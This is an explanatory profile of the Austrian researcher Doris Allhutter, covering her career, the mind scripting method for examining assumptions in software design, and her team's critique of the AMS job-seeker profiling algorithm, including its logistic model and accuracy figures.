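# Doris Allhutter: career and work on software design, welfare algorithms and public-sector AI

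## Who is Doris Allhutter, and what has her career been?

Doris Allhutter is a political scientist at the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. She studies how ideas about society get into software, and how that software then affects people's lives. Her best-known work is a 2020 study of the "AMS algorithm", the statistical system of Austria's public employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice, or AMS) for sorting job seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. She did the study with her ITA colleague Astrid Mager and researchers from the Vienna University of Technology. Earlier, she developed mind scripting, a method in which people write down memories of their own work and analyze the texts together to find the assumptions in them. Since the 2020 study, she has worked on AUTO-WELF, a research project on automated welfare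 services in eight European countries, and on a 2026 report to the Austrian parliament about digital public administration.

Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make science and technology and how these and society shape each other. An STS researcher might observe how a programming team decides who the "typical user" is. Technology assessment is more practical. Its practitioners study the social consequences of technologies to advise parliaments, governments and the public, usually for a client and to a deadline.

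The model for the ITA was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972 to give it independent advice and closed in 1995 under a later majority. Nentwich and Fuchs (2021), in *Three Decades of Institutionalised TA in Austria*, describe how the physicist Ernest Braun argued in 1984 for an Austrian body that would advise policymakers just as directly. The model did not transfer well, because Austria's administration was stronger than its parliament, and scientists and politicians kept their distance from each other. The Academy of Sciences instead started a small working group in 1985, which became a separate research unit in 1988 and an institute in 1994. Its relationship with parliament has been intermittent. Nentwich and Fuchs are insiders (Michael Nentwich has directed the ITA since 2006), but they openly discuss the strain of serving academic standards and outside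 clients at once. Allhutter has done both kinds of work, writing theoretical articles for STS journals and reports for decision-makers.

### Education and the doctorate on EU internet policy

Allhutter studied economics at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU), then took the postgraduate programme "Governance in Europe" at Vienna's Institute for Advanced Studies. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, she taught political science and communication at the University of Vienna from 2002 to 2005, and was a researcher and lecturer in WU's department of gender and diversity management from 2003 to 2007. In 2007 she completed a doctorate in political science at the University of Vienna, with a thesis on digital pornography and the European Union's internet policy.

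She had set out the argument three years earlier in a journal article, *Illegale und schädigende Internetinhalte* ("Illegal and harmful internet content", 2004). The EU had been working on rules for such content since the mid-1990s, and its documents dealt mostly with child pornography and racism. Mainstream pornography was by then one of the most profitable parts of the internet business, and Allhutter asked whether the EU institutions linked it to inequality between women and men and, if so, which fundamental rights they invoked.

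Allhutter used policy framing analysis, a method from the sociology of social movements. A frame is the way a political actor presents a problem to justify the action it wants. Frames compete, and a frame gains weight over the others when an institution adopts it. Allhutter therefore read the documents that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council produced on a single measure, the EU's multiannual action plan for safer use of the internet. She examined how each institution defined the problem and whether its definition included gender. She also placed each institution on a range between accepting that the state may restrict free expression or privacy to protect people from harm and stressing the individual's defence against the state, above all against censorship.

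Allhutter also wanted to know which feminist theory informed any attention to gender, because the theories lead to opposite policies. Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon held that pornography subordinates women and is an act of discrimination, so free speech should not protect it. Liberal feminists such as Nadine Strossen also found most existing pornography discriminatory, but they rejected censorship, which authorities had traditionally used against feminist, lesbian and gay material. Poststructuralist writers such as Judith Butler and Drucilla Cornell belonged to neither camp and questioned how any norm about sexuality comes to seem natural and whom it excludes. Allhutter argued that an analyst has to determine whether an official who speaks of "protecting women" is drawing on Dworkin and MacKinnon's position or on an older concern with public morals.

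The Commission proposed the action plan in November 1997. In June 1998 Parliament asked for 23 changes, of which the Commission accepted 20 and the Council only ten. Parliament rejected the Council's text at second reading but later withdrew its amendments, and the plan passed in January 1999. The plan was non-binding and centred on industry self-regulation, filtering and rating systems, and campaigns to make users aware of risks.

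Allhutter found that gender-specific problems such as pornography and the trafficking of women first appeared in this policy field with the action plan, and only in outline. By the end of the 1990s, the protection of minors had become the dominant theme. The debate had begun with human dignity, but its tone became more cheerful during the negotiations, with "safer use" as a way of promoting the internet industry. She traced the main differences between the institutions' frames to how each institution defined illegal and harmful content and where it stood between restricting rights and defending liberties.

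Allhutter sketched a large network of industry associations, consumer groups and civil rights organisations around the EU institutions but left it out of her analysis, and she said she was not trying to explain how particular wordings came about. The article is therefore good evidence of what the institutions wrote, but much weaker evidence of why they wrote it or how far lobbying by internet companies accounts for the friendlier tone.

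The book that followed, *Dispositive digitaler Pornografie* (2009), is 315 pages long and broader in scope. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's word for a web of talk, practices, institutions and material things that together exercise power. One part of the book covers EU policy, another the ethical debate, and another digital pornography as a technical artefact that people design and produce. In a review, Claudia Münzing (2010) summarised the book's thesis, which is that pornography as mass culture depends on constant change yet keeps reproducing sexist, racist and ethnocentric structures. The chapter on technology introduces the subject of Allhutter's later work, since it concerns what happens when people build social assumptions into a digital product. She was still writing about pornography in 2016, in a handbook entry that covered material for virtual-reality headsets.

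### Electronic participation, 2008 onwards

Allhutter joined the ITA in 2008 as a postdoctoral researcher on electronic participation, the use of the internet to involve citizens in political decisions. For DEMO-net, a European research network in this field, she worked on reviews of existing research and a framework for evaluating participation projects. In a 2009 paper, she and the ITA researcher Georg Aichholzer assessed the state of the practice in Austria. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary, they found that the number of projects had recently risen markedly and that policymakers were increasingly interested, but that politicians and officials were ambivalent about involving citizens. Aichholzer and Allhutter took a top-down, public-policy perspective, so the paper is a weaker guide to what participants gained from taking part.

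Her next project, e2democracy, was also with Aichholzer and focused on participants. Local climate initiatives in Austria, Germany and Spain set up panels of citizens who used online calculators to track their own carbon dioxide emissions over a long period and received feedback. The researchers wanted to find out whether taking part, combined with regular measurement, would help a town reach its climate targets. In a 2012 paper they reported that panel members learned about the effects of their habits, became more aware, made more effort and felt more able to act, and that their emissions fell slightly.

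That is a modest result, and the paper presents it as one. Most of the gains were in knowledge and motivation, which are easier to change than heating or travel. The panels combined participation with feedback, so the finding doesn't show how much effect either would have alone. The team published the full evaluation in three chapters of a 2016 volume on evaluating e-participation, well after Allhutter's main interest had shifted to the people who write software.

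### Fellowships and funded projects

Allhutter began moving into the study of software development as a social as well as a technical process before her e-participation work ended. In 2011 she was on a research stay at the Centre for Science Studies at Lancaster University in England, and in 2013 she went to the University of California, Berkeley, on a fellowship from the Austrian Marshall Plan Foundation. By then she had won the grant that made the new subject her main one. In *Elise Richter Programme* (2012), the Austrian Academy of Sciences announced a four-year position for her under an Austrian Science Fund (FWF) scheme for senior postdocs. Her habilitation, the qualification for university teaching that follows a doctorate, was on the same topic.

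Sources differ on when this grant ended. The FWF, which funded it, lists it as V273, worth €339,915 and running from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2020. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, in *A socio-political approach to practices in software development*, gives the same starting month but an end in November 2019. The funder's dates seem safer for the grant's formal duration. Either way, the four-year position stretched over six or seven years, during which Allhutter also had a research stay at Vassar College in New York State in 2019.

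Allhutter later moved back towards policy advice. She was one of the researchers on a project about blackouts with the Austrian Institute of Technology, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences describes in *Portrait* as meant for legislators. In October 2025 the ITA began a study for parliament on the digital transformation of public administration, according to *Digital transformation of public administration* by EPTA, the network of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies. Allhutter, Fabian Fischer, Jaro Habiger and Tanja Schönanger wrote the final report, *Digitale Transformation der öffentlichen Verwaltung in Österreich*, which came out in June 2026.

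| Years | Project and subject | Funder or client, and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from 2008 | DEMO-net: research on electronic participation and how to evaluate it | European research network |
| Publications 2010–2016 | e2democracy: citizen panels and local climate targets | Georg Aichholzer (ITA); local initiatives in Austria, Germany and Spain |
| 2013 | Stay at Berkeley: practices and affect in the development of information systems | Austrian Marshall Plan Foundation |
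| 2013–2020 | Elise Richter position: social power relations in software design | FWF, grant V273; Lucy Suchman (Lancaster), Yvonne Dittrich (Copenhagen) |
| Report 2020 | The AMS algorithm | Astrid Mager (ITA); Vienna University of Technology |
| Report 2022 | Secure power supply and preparation for blackouts | For Austrian legislators; Austrian Institute of Technology; Stefan Strauß and Michael Ornetzeder |
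| 2022–2025 | AUTO-WELF: automated welfare services in eight European countries | Anne Kaun, Stine Lomborg, Christian Pentzold, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska |
| 2025–2026 | Digital transformation of public administration | Austrian parliament; Fabian Fischer, Jaro Habiger, Tanja Schönanger |

### Teaching, awards and present position

Allhutter has taught throughout her career, in the University of Vienna's master's programmes in gender studies and in science, technology and society, and at the Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Vienna University of Technology. The University of Vienna lists her summer 2025 seminar on the politics of "socio-materiality", the idea that social relations and material things take shape together. After the Elise Richter years, she had two more stays abroad, at Paderborn University in Germany in 2021 and as an associate fellow at the University of Toronto's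 Digital Curation Institute in 2021/22. In autumn 2021 she gave online talks for a Toronto audience on requirements engineering, the stage of a software project when people decide what a system has to do.

In 2020 she received a Käthe Leichter Prize for research on women, gender and equality in working life. Several bodies give prizes under that name each year. Hers came from the Vienna Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees, while the state prize went to Gabriele Zuna-Kratky, according to the *Jahresliste der Preisträgerinnen* of the Bundeskanzleramt (Austria's Federal Chancellery). Allhutter said at the time that promises that technology is rational and neutral often hide structural inequality, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' report *Doris Allhutter receives Käthe-Leichter Award* (2021). In the same year STS-Austria, the national association for her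 field, elected her to its board.

The FWF also lists the 2020 Olga Amsterdamska Award among the distinctions of her project, but the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology gave the award to Janet Vertesi and David Ribes as editors of the handbook *digitalSTS*, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences in *Amsterdamska Award* (2020). Allhutter wrote one of the chapters.

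Her job title varies from page to page. An English profile from the Austrian Academy of Sciences still calls her a senior postdoc and treats the Elise Richter project as current, so the text dates from before the grant ended. In the profile *Doris Allhutter*, written around 2021/22, Allhutter calls herself a tenured senior scientist. The ITA was already using "Senior Scientist" in September 2020, so the postdoc label is out of date. She was still at the institute in July 2026, when the Austrian Academy of Sciences presented the parliamentary study in *Digital Transformation of Public Administration* (2026) and quoted her as its author.

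## How did she study gender and values in software design?

Allhutter began studying software teams at WU Vienna before she had finished her doctorate. From March 2005 to February 2007 she worked there with S. John on the project "Gendered Software Design". Its head was Edeltraud Hanappi-Egger, a computer scientist by training who researched gender and diversity in organisations and later became WU's rector. *Unrealistically embodied* (2006), a four-page workshop paper from the project, examined the ideas about gender behind "realistic" computer games. The work continued after the funding ended. In a 2008 conference paper listed by WU, Allhutter and Hanappi-Egger asked how "discourse", meaning shared ways of talking and thinking, takes effect in software engineering.

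The project started from the problem that developers seldom have future users present and must imagine what those users know, want and own. Many small technical decisions follow from this picture. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich used the term "script" for the assumptions about use that designers build into a product and that then steer how people can use it. Els Rommes, a Dutch researcher, added gender to this idea. Designers favour some images of the user over others, consciously or not, and Rommes calls the resulting script a "gender script" when it shows a gender pattern.

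Corinna Bath (2009), in *From Gender Analysis to Technology Design Methodologies*, collected cases that show the different ways such scripts arise. The designers of Digital City Amsterdam, an early public internet platform, wanted access for everyone, but Rommes found that they had assumed the typical user was like them, with a new computer, online experience and a habit of learning by trial and error. She called this the "I-methodology". The designers were mostly men and the platform suited people like them, although nobody had decided to exclude women.

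Other designers did consider women but relied on stereotypes. Aaron Marcus designed a rounded dialogue box for choosing fonts, intended for white American women, on the theory that women like curves. When researchers tested it, people of both sexes preferred a squarer version and strongly disliked the "female" one. Designers of early word processors assumed that secretaries would always be beginners. Users can ignore or rework the script built into a design, but it makes some uses easier than others.

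Allhutter wanted to understand why a design idea seems sensible to its designers before anyone tests the product. A usability test can expose a bad dialogue box without explaining the reasoning behind it, and the designers may carry the same idea into their next product.

### Deconstructive design

Allhutter and Hanappi-Egger proposed mind scripting in 2005 to make such assumptions visible. Allhutter and Roswitha Hofmann later built a fuller procedure around it, which they called deconstructive design. Deconstructing an idea here means showing that something that seems natural rests on conventions that could have been different.

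In *A deconstructivist methodology for software engineering* (2010), Allhutter criticised existing approaches, including value-sensitive design. That approach, introduced by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues, asks developers to put values such as justice and human welfare at the centre of their work. Allhutter objected that it starts from values someone has already defined and tries to get engineers to take them into account. She wanted development teams to examine how their own routines produce values, and whose view counts when people disagree.

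She was also wary of "diversity" as companies used the word. A firm that asks what women or older people need from a product can easily end up attributing stereotyped preferences to them, as with the rounded box. Allhutter also argued that an outside observer can record how a team works, but that observation alone doesn't uncover the meanings people attach to what they do or help the team question them.

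Her model of learning came from management research. In "single-loop" learning, people ask whether they are doing things right, and in "double-loop" learning, whether they are doing the right things. Robert Flood and Norma Romm added a third loop, in which people ask whether something counts as right because powerful people support it, and whether those people are powerful because others think them right. Allhutter considered the first two questions routine in software work, where teams check both that a program functions and that its specification is adequate, but she found the third missing. She extended it from powerful people to widely held beliefs, because these can suppress alternatives as effectively as a manager can.

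The procedure has three steps. First, the team picks a "boundary object" that matters to its current project. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer coined this term for things that several groups share but understand differently, such as classification systems, databases or quality standards. "Quality" is a good candidate in software, because a programmer, a graphic designer and a manager can all demand it without noticing that they mean different things.

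In the second step, the team uses mind scripting to find out how its members understand the object, individually and as a group. Allhutter considered agreement as important as disagreement. Conflicting views can delay a project, but a shared view may have kept the team from thinking of an alternative.

Finally, the team renegotiates the object. Allhutter borrowed the term "trading zone" for the setting where people from different professions exchange ideas and agree on terms without having to adopt one another's outlook. She did not expect consensus. The members may still understand "quality" in several ways at the end, but they should know what these are and which values each involves.

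### How mind scripting works

Mind scripting draws on collective memory work, which Frigga Haug and other West German feminists developed around 1980. Participants in Haug's groups wrote short scenes from their own lives, usually in the third person to gain some distance. They then read the texts together, looking for clichés, contradictions and gaps. Haug wanted to understand how people actively fit themselves into social expectations, so the participants were both researchers and subjects.

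Allhutter moved this practice into the workplace, where members of a development team write down memories related to what they are designing. She treats the texts as stories through which developers make sense of their experience, rather than as accurate records of events, and the group analyses this sense-making. The members take each text apart and compare how the writers explain things, what they treat as obvious and where their explanations match. For a while they look at their own work as outsiders might. Then they return to the boundary object and discuss what they had been taking for granted about it.

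The theory behind this comes largely from Michel Foucault and Judith Butler. Butler argued that people produce gender by repeating conventional acts, rather than expressing something already fixed inside them. If that is right, a team can produce a gender script through its normal work, even if no designer is prejudiced, and can in principle stop doing so. Allhutter's main article on the method, *Mind Scripting: A Method for Deconstructive Design* (2012), uses selected results from her fieldwork to show it in practice. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary, researchers can use the method to analyse how gender and technology take shape together, and teams can use it to reflect on how they work.

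An invented example, not one of Allhutter's cases, can illustrate the sequence. Everyone at a game studio agrees that its next game should be "realistic". Each team member writes about a moment when a game felt real. In one text, "he" stays late with two colleagues until a fight scene looks right. The group compares the texts and notices that the person who judges realism is always an experienced male player from inside the studio. Somebody points out that the studio also asks the same few colleagues when it sets the difficulty of its games. The team now has to decide whether it wants that player as its standard, which it had never discussed because "realistic" had sounded like a technical goal.

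The example also shows the method's main weaknesses. The texts are evidence of how the members talk about their work, but establishing that the assumption shaped the game would require design documents, test records or an account of the options the team rejected. A group that sets out to find hidden ideas about gender will probably find some, and another group might read the same pages differently. Writing the memories as a team also doesn't remove the office hierarchy. A junior programmer may leave out an episode that would embarrass the boss, although hierarchy is one of the things Allhutter wants to examine.

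There is little evidence that mind scripting works. In 2010 Allhutter called her paper conceptual work in progress and said that the method had been tried in two case studies with commercial development teams. She thought it needed more research before it could become a lasting routine. She reported no change in a finished product. The case studies show that working developers will do the exercise, but not that they build different software afterwards or that any difference lasts. To find out, researchers could follow the teams' products over time, ideally alongside those of similar teams that had not taken part.

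The later Elise Richter project could have filled this gap. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, it was meant to apply, develop and evaluate deconstructive design with development teams. The project's publication list includes work on user experience, feminist theory and semantic technologies, but none of the titles mentions such an evaluation.

In 2008, Allhutter and Hanappi-Egger's *Deconstructing the Social Shaping of Technology* presented mind scripting as a research method and a "reflection tool". Two years later, Allhutter wrote that it should widen a team's room for action and encourage members to improve their process together. On this account, mind scripting succeeds when a team can argue openly about something it used to assume, which is a more modest claim than a promise of fairer products.

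Allhutter's method leaves the outcome to the team, which fits a little awkwardly with her view, in *Ideological Practices, Affect and Performativity in Computing*, that technology should serve everyone's wellbeing rather than economic interests. A commercial team could complete all three steps, recognise that it designs for affluent young men, and decide to carry on because they are the ones who pay. The method would have worked as intended, but Allhutter might not be satisfied. This suggests that reflection inside a company needs some outside pressure to change much.

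### Semantic technologies and the people behind them

During the Elise Richter years, Allhutter turned from individual products to the data models underlying many of them. Her main example was semantic technology. Halford and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic web practices infrastructural politics and the future of the web* that the original web linked documents for people to read, whereas a semantic web adds structured meaning that machines can process.

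A semantic system stores the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" as two things, Marie Curie and Warsaw, and a relation between them, "born in". It relies on a formal model, called an ontology, that defines what a person is, what a place is and what "born in" can connect. Software can then combine the statement with others from unrelated databases to answer questions that can't be answered from any single page.

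Allhutter is interested in how people write data models. Some categories, such as birthplace, cause little trouble, but others do. For example, if a model of households requires each one to have a single "head", two partners who regard themselves as equals can't be recorded that way, and every application built on the model inherits the ranking. People who use those applications may never learn that the model could have been written differently.

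According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Allhutter argues that linking data makes some things visible and hides others, so data models create realities that only seem neutral. Developers use technical methods to build the models, but they also decide what ought to count. If they don't reflect on those decisions, she expects the result mostly to follow existing power relations, including those of gender and class.

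To explain how this happens, she drew on the work of the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad as well as Butler's. The project's central term, "material-discursive performativity", refers roughly to the way words and technical objects together reproduce social relations in everyday practice. For example, a database category is a linguistic convention, but it is also a field that a clerk has to fill in before the next screen will open. Clerks who repeatedly fill in that field make the category more real, whatever they think of it.

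Allhutter brought this research together in "Of 'Working Ontologists' and 'High-Quality Human Components'", a chapter in the infrastructure section of the 2019 handbook *DigitalSTS*. The title refers to the specialists who write ontologies and to people described as components of a machine. Both are part of what she calls the politics of semantic infrastructures. Specialists have to decide which distinctions a system will recognise, and the system also depends on human labour that calling it "automated" tends to conceal.

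She had been working on the second theme for some years. In December 2015 she gave a talk in Vienna on human labour in new information infrastructures. A month later she spoke there, with a contribution from B. Bargetz, on "microwork", the small online tasks that companies pay for by the piece. By 2022 she was talking about "colonial labor relations" in the semantic foundations of machine learning. Considering this labour changes the question she had asked at WU, because thousands of scattered pieceworkers can't easily meet and write down their memories as a development team can, and they have little say over the categories they apply.

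Halford and colleagues give some independent support to Allhutter's argument about categories. When they tried to apply semantic web techniques to research questions about social class, ageing and health, they found that linking the data took a lot of work to decide what exists and what counts as knowledge. This makes it hard to see an ontology as simply describing the world. Allhutter also claims that unexamined choices mostly favour groups that are already powerful. This is plausible but has to be shown for each model, because some categories are arbitrary without benefiting anyone in particular.

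### "Deconstructing FAT"

In January 2020, Allhutter and Bettina Berendt, a computer scientist then at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran a mind scripting workshop for researchers who were trying to make software fairer. It took place in Barcelona at ACM FAT*, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Many computer scientists in this field look for ways to detect discrimination in algorithms and to "debias" them, that is, to correct data or models that treat groups differently.

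Debiasing requires a researcher to decide, before any calculation, which groups to compare and which differences between them are unfair. The choice of a mathematical measure may partly settle these questions. Allhutter and Berendt wanted to know what researchers draw on when they make such choices. They suspected that disciplinary habits, local culture and the researchers' own social position all play a part, often without the researchers noticing. Researchers in the field had been asking who gets to define bias, and the two organisers asked this about the participants, including themselves.

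According to ACM FAT*'s *CRAFT Sessions in the Plenary Room*, the organisers selected an interdisciplinary panel of FAT researchers for the exercise and limited attendance to 25. The panelists wrote down memories, according to the Cyprus Center for Algorithmic Transparency's *Deconstructing FAT* (2020), an announcement of a later talk by Berendt. Panel and audience then worked together on how discrimination in society, everyday research habits and standard computing concepts had become intertwined. The workshop took more than one session, and ACM FAT*'s *Program Schedule* (2020) lists a 90-minute continuation on the afternoon of 30 January. Berendt's talk that November covered two such workshops.

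These accounts describe the workshop's purpose and procedure, but they include no memory text, no assumption that the group uncovered and no algorithm that anyone changed as a result. The workshop therefore extends mind scripting from commercial developers to academic critics of software, but adds little evidence of its effects. The selected conference panel was also an easier audience than a product team with a release date, because its members had come to talk about fairness and most did not have to agree on a specification.

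Even so, few technical researchers had asked for this kind of discussion. The workshop was part of CRAFT, a programme of sessions for critics of the field. In a retrospective published through ACM FAT*, CRAFT's chairs, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses, reported that only two of the 52 proposals they received came from computer scientists in the FAT community. They counted one session that explicitly asked what computer scientists and engineers could do to look inwards. They didn't name it, but the description fits Allhutter and Berendt's workshop. The chairs were disappointed that technical researchers had largely stayed away and suspected that pressure to publish was one reason, since examining one's own assumptions in a workshop doesn't produce a paper.

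## What did she and her colleagues find about the AMS algorithm, and did it hold up?

Three weeks after the Barcelona workshop, Allhutter, Cech and three colleagues published *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), a study of the system that Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to use on job seekers nationwide. They argued that the algorithm was not neutral and would probably move help away from people already at a disadvantage in the labour market. The AMS never introduced the system nationwide, so nobody can check that forecast directly. Since then, other researchers have tried part of the model on real job seekers, and Austrian courts have examined whether the software or the advisers made the decisions.

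### The team and its publications

Allhutter led the work with Astrid Mager, who had her own FWF project, "Algorithmic Imaginaries". Florian Cech and Fabian Fischer came from the Centre for Informatics and Society at the Vienna University of Technology, and Gabriel Grill was a doctoral student at the University of Michigan's School of Information. The team could therefore examine the statistics as well as the policy. According to EPTA's *AMS algorithm*, the project ran from August 2019 to October 2020.

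The research produced two main publications. One is a paper published in the journal *Frontiers in Big Data* in February 2020, which the FWF paid for through Allhutter's and Mager's grants. The other is a 120-page report in German, which Vitt (2020) announced for the Vienna University of Technology that November in *Socio-Technical Analysis of the so-called AMS-Algorithm*. According to the ITA's *AMS algorithm*, the Chamber of Labour commissioned the study behind the report. The Chamber represents employees, so it had a stake in the subject, and its Vienna branch also gave Allhutter her Käthe Leichter Prize. The study recommended that job seekers have the right to see and contest their classification, and that public bodies consult the public before using such systems.

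Grill, Fischer and Cech wrote a follow-up paper in 2023, and that November Fischer and Mager were still lecturing on the study in *Algorithmic systems in public administration*.

### How the system sorted people

In *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, Bachberger-Strolz traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was growing faster than the budget for training and other support. The AMS started work on the system in 2016 and hired a research firm, Synthesis Forschung, to develop it. Testing began in November 2018, and the AMS eventually set 1 January 2021 as the date from which advisers would have to use it.

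The system used data the AMS already had from job seekers and social security records. It considered each person's gender, age group, citizenship, education, occupation, health, care duties, employment history and earlier contacts with the AMS, plus the state of the regional labour market. Many of these variables were crude. The system recorded health impairment only as yes or no, classed every occupation as either "production" or "service", and counted care duties only for women. The AMS's president, Herbert Buchinger, defended the last choice by saying that care duties had hardly any effect on men's job prospects.

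From these data the system estimated a short-term and a long-term chance of finding unsubsidised work, and sorted people accordingly.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within 7 months | Quick placement, little training |
| B | Everyone else | The full range, including costly training |
| C | At most a 25% chance of 180 days' work within 24 months | Cheaper help, mostly from an outside organisation |

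The AMS reasoned that people in group A would find work anyway, and that in its experience expensive programmes did little for those in group C.

The AMS algorithm was a set of 96 models, one for each combination of two targets, four populations and 12 points in time. Synthesis modelled people with a complete four-year employment record separately from three groups with incomplete data: young adults, people with a "migration background" and others with gaps. It recalculated the chances at 12 points, from registration to the 48th month of unemployment.

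In October 2018 Synthesis published one of these as an illustration, and its coefficient for women, −0.14, caused a public outcry. The illustration was a logistic regression. This kind of model starts from a base value, adds a coefficient for each of a person's characteristics, and converts the total *s* into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

The odds of finding work, *p* / (1 − *p*), then equal e^*s*, so adding −0.14 to the total multiplies the odds by e^−0.14, or about 0.87. If a man has a 67% chance of finding work, his odds are 0.67 / 0.33, or about 2.03. An otherwise identical woman has odds of about 1.77, or a 64% chance. He goes into group A, and she goes into group B and gets more support.

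In this example the deduction helps the woman, at least if she wants a course. This is because the coefficient comes from the short-term model, as Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, and that model only decides who enters group A. The long-term model decides who enters group C. If the long-term model contained the same deduction, a man with a 27% chance would stay in group B, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 24% chance and drop into group C. The concern about discrimination therefore centres on group C, where a lower score means less help.

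Many people could have been affected. In *Algorithmic Welfare*, a lecture at Linz, Allhutter (2021) reported that women were about twice as likely as men to be in the low group at the start of unemployment. People with incomplete data were almost twice as likely to be in it as people with complete data.

### The team's arguments and the AMS's replies

The researchers collected press reports, slides and official papers from December 2017 to August 2019 and closely analysed eight documents. These included two papers by Synthesis, the AMS's answers to the Ombud for Equal Treatment and to the digital rights group Epicenter Works, and reports by the Court of Auditors and the Ombudsman Board. The researchers had no access to the AMS's data and interviewed no advisers or job seekers. The documents are good evidence of how institutions designed and justified the system, but they can't show how advisers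 would use it, which the researchers said needed further study.

They drew on the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's concept of coproduction, which holds that a society's knowledge and its ways of governing shape each other. Since the 1990s Austria had moved towards "activation", a policy that treats unemployment mainly as a problem for the unemployed person to overcome. The AMS measured its own success by how quickly its clients returned to work and how long they stayed employed. Synthesis then built its models to predict the same outcomes, and the scores gave the AMS an apparently factual reason to spend money where it would most improve its results. By February 2019 the responsible ministry also expected the system to save staff and money.

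The model can create cumulative disadvantage. If employers have long passed over a group, its members have worse employment records, and the model gives them lower scores. More of them land in group C and get less help, so fewer find work, and the next version of the model learns from that result. The AMS replied that the scores reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Johannes Kopf, a member of its board, said the system "logically" could not itself discriminate.

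Both descriptions could be true. A score can accurately reflect discrimination by employers, and the AMS can still make matters worse by acting on it. The model couldn't be used to settle the important question of whether people in group C would have benefited from the training they lost, because it predicted who would find work rather than who would gain from a course. Achterhold and colleagues add that the predictions assumed advisers would keep giving help as they had before. Allhutter and colleagues noted that Australia, Ireland and Sweden used profiling for the opposite purpose, to give people at high risk of long-term unemployment extra support early.

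The planned cuts to support were also smaller than some accounts suggest. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in group C could still use 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not the expensive specialised training. People under 25 were to keep full support whatever their score. These exceptions weaken the feedback argument but don't refute it, because the expensive training may be the support that changes someone's prospects.

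One objection is that the model treated unemployment as a personal trait, because almost every variable described the job seeker. The law also allowed the AMS to collect data on employers' hiring behaviour, but the model didn't use it. An older woman would therefore see her age and gender lower her score, when the cause might be firms that reject older women. Buchinger answered that the AMS wanted a prediction as close as possible to people's real chances, which doesn't address this objection. Still, any tool for choosing who gets a course has to describe individuals, so the objection is stronger against the policy than against the software.

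The team also objected that the model added up separate deductions for being a woman, being over 50 and so on, although discrimination against, say, women of Turkish descent may be worse than the two disadvantages added together. This is a fair criticism of the published regression, but it may not apply to the system itself. Achterhold and colleagues say that the regression only represented the procedure actually used, which was a stratification. This method groups past clients who share a combination of characteristics and counts how many found work, so it doesn't have to assume that disadvantages add up. But some combinations contain too few people for a reliable comparison, a weakness Allhutter raised in her 2021 lecture.

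**Precision.** Synthesis reported only precision, the share of people placed in a group who belonged there. It was 80 to 84% for group A and 81 to 91% for group C, with no figure for group B. Allhutter and colleagues objected that precision leaves out the people a model misses. Suppose 30 out of 100 people belong in group A. One model places 30 people in the group, 24 of them correctly, and misses six. Another places only ten, eight of them correctly, and misses 22. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first classifies 88 of the 100 people correctly and the second classifies 76 correctly.

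The researchers were right that the figures were incomplete. But the missed cases are mostly people who stay in group B and get more help than the AMS intended, which costs the AMS money. Precision does reflect the more harmful mistake of putting someone in group C who would have found work. By Synthesis's figures, this happened to 9 to 19% of the people in group C. The more serious gap was that Synthesis gave figures for only nine selected groups, and none for people with a "migration background" at the start of unemployment. In her lecture, Allhutter gave a range of 69 to 94% for other segments and estimated that about 120,000 people had wrong results.

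The AMS said it had set the thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in group B, where they would do job seekers the least harm. In its reply to Epicenter Works, the AMS (2019) put the algorithm's hit rate at about 80 or 85%, depending on the target, and argued that it should be compared with advisers judging alone. That is a reasonable standard, but Allhutter's team didn't test the system against it. The Ombudsman Board reported that advisers tended to be more pessimistic than the software. Allhutter and colleagues suggested that the advisers might have been more cautious about the risk of long-term unemployment.

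**The adviser as "social corrective".** The AMS presented the score as a "second opinion" and left the final decision to the adviser, who could consider motivation and other things missing from the data. Allhutter and colleagues thought this role conflicted with the AMS's claim that the system was objective and saved time, because advisers were expected to explain the score, spot its mistakes and justify overruling it in short appointments. The team feared that busy advisers would simply accept the score, as most had with a similar system in Poland.

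Allhutter's lecture included a scenario about "Schifteh A.", a non-EU citizen with good qualifications. The model gives her a 22% chance and puts her in group C, partly because it doesn't distinguish a school-leaving certificate from higher education. Her adviser thinks her prospects are very good, but follows the system's suggestion and moves her up only to group B. Schifteh begins to doubt herself, accepts a course and applies for jobs later than she had planned. The scenario illustrates how even a correction could do harm, but doesn't show how often this would happen.

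Allhutter and Mager (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?*, later summarised the ITA report's findings on bias. They pointed to the crude variables and the inherited inequality, and said that a model based on past years couldn't respond properly to sudden change, such as the economic crisis at the time.

### A test on young job seekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the model's fairness on data about real people. They used a survey of job seekers who had registered in Vienna in 2014, linked to official employment records, and selected 678 people under 25. They rebuilt the model for young adults from its published coefficients and tested it on 30% of the sample. Because the AMS didn't plan to put people under 25 in group C, the test covered only how the model divided people between groups A and B.

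The model did poorly. It classified 67% of people correctly, but about two thirds of the sample had not found enough work to count as re-employed, so a rule that put everyone in group B would have done about as well. Of the people it placed in group A, only 50% had found work, compared with 73% in the model's documentation. It identified only 15% of those who did find work. The 50% figure is based on only about 20 people, although the whole sample gave similar results.

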